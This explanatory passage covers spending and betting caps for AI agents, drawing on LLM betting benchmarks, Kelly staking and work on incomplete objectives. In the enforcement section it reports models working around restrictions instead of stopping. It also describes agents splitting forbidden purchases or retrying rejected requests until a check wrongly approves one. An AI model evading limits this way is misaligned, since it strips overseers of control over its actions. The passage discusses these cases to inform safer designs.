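The $70 cap limited each bet but not how much the model could lose in a game. A $30 limit on total losses would have prevented bankruptcy in every version of the game, provided that the software refused any bet that could push losses past the limit.

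*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. Each had to bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. The aim was to maximize long-term growth, as in Kelly betting. Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
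| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Six of the 25 runs ended with no money, and only three made a profit. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 percent, and the models had to bet at least a penny on every matchday. On average, each model's forecasts were less accurate than the odds on the bets it placed. Because the models had no real edge, neither an exposure cap nor betting a fraction of the Kelly stake would have made these bets profitable, but either could have slowed the losses.

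Some losses came from how models carried out their plans. In seven runs, a model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. In one of them, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter Kelly formula and later accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98 percent of its remaining money, on a single match. A better formula would not have helped, because the model wasn't using the one it had, but a 5 percent cap in the betting software would have limited the bet to about £5,800.

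Other mistakes came from gaps in the data. Luton Town had just been promoted and had no Premier League matches in the records, which began in 1993. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its apparent edge on a match involving Burnley, another promoted team, was implausible, but followed its statistical model anyway.

### Accurate forecasts and ruinous stakes

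More recent models forecast better, but accuracy alone does not make Kelly stakes safe. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate than the market prices, measured by average squared error.

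Gu and colleagues simulated several ways of betting on the forecasts, assuming the bets did not move prices. One rule divided a fixed budget among contracts, buying more where the gap between the forecast and the price was larger. The table compares its returns with those from Kelly betting, which are calculated from the differences they report. GPT-5.5 appears twice because they tested it with different prompts.

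| Model | Bets in proportion to the gap | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +39% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +27% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | +17% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | +7% | −100% |

Kelly betting lost almost everything with four of the five sets of forecasts. It made a gain with GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, but the confidence interval was too wide to be reassuring, running from an almost total loss to a gain of more than 200 million percent. Gu and colleagues attribute Kelly's poor results to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. If a contract costs 50 cents and a model gives the event a 98 percent chance, the Kelly stake is 96 percent of wealth. A few wrong forecasts like that are enough to ruin a bettor whose forecasts are good on average.

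Agent builders often respond by scaling down the stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that bets a quarter of the Kelly stake because its probability is only an estimate. In the example above, it would bet 24 percent of its wealth, still nearly five times what a 5 percent cap would allow.

However, the same forecasts also give a reason not to set a cap too low. Gu and colleagues tried a rule that bet less when the model disagreed more with the market. For the three models that beat the market, this rule's returns were 28 to 39 percentage points lower than those of the rule that bet more. These models' large disagreements with the market were often worth betting on. In a separate simulation with forecasters less accurate than the market, the best of the three rules tested increased the stake more slowly as the disagreement grew.

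### What a cap has to cover

A limit on each action does not limit the total, so the designer also needs a limit on the total over some period. An agent allowed to stake 5 percent of its wealth on each bet can put half of it at risk by placing ten bets at once. Similarly, an agent forbidden to make a $10,000 purchase can divide it into ten permitted purchases of $1,000.

Separate agents can also make the same mistake. Suppose a firm runs ten trading agents and lets each stake 5 percent of the firm's capital. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious error on a given day, the chance that all ten err together is one in 10 billion. If the error instead comes from a world model they all share, the chance is 10 percent, and the firm could lose half its capital. Agreement among agents that share a model may therefore provide little more evidence than one agent's judgment.

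Besanson's design passes an agent's limits on to its sub-agents, so the agent cannot avoid a rule by delegating the forbidden action. For a spending limit, the sub-agents also need to draw on a shared balance, because ten sub-agents that each inherit a $1,000 limit could otherwise spend $10,000 in total.

A cap can also leave out a resource that matters. In a related problem that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed in 2020, a designer cares about many features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually improves the included features at the expense of the rest. Under the conditions of their proof, the result can become arbitrarily bad for the designer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested keeping the omitted features unchanged, or letting people revise the objective as the agent works.

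Their result concerns incomplete objectives, but an incomplete set of caps creates a similar problem. If a delivery company caps its agent's spending on fuel and wages, the agent may save money by neglecting vehicle maintenance. Banks likewise took on riskier assets while staying within a leverage limit.

When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of turns, the trained AI agents made more app calls per turn. Under three of the training rules, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The researchers had encouraged this and it did no harm, but it shows that a limit on turns does not limit the number of calls.

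Mguni and colleagues saw a similar shift in a simulated running robot. With a budget of 200 interventions, about 20 percent were of a type whose effects persisted after the decision, compared with about 41 percent with budgets of 50 or 100. A designer who limits the number of actions may therefore also need to limit their size or duration. In the diabetes simulation, the cap counted interventions but not units of insulin, so a separate safety check blocked insulin when glucose seemed likely to fall too low. That check relied on a glucose forecast, so it was not a hard cap.

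### Enforcement outside the agent

An agent that decides whether a limit applies can get that decision wrong too. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models, during evaluations and internal use, had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A payment system or betting software that enforces the limit prevents this, provided the agent cannot alter the check or use another route.

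Besanson's design checks hard limits before or during an action, because a later check can only record the damage. Other checks monitor actions in progress, review completed ones and refer some decisions to people. As expected, the system allowed no hard-limit violations in a simulated purchasing task when its checks recognized every forbidden action. When Besanson made the checks less reliable, the remaining violations depended on how often the checks failed.

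Even rare failures matter when an agent keeps trying. If a check wrongly approves one forbidden request in 1,000, and each request is an independent trial, an agent that submits 1,000 variations of a forbidden request has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The system should therefore also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending the agent after three refusals until a person has reviewed them.
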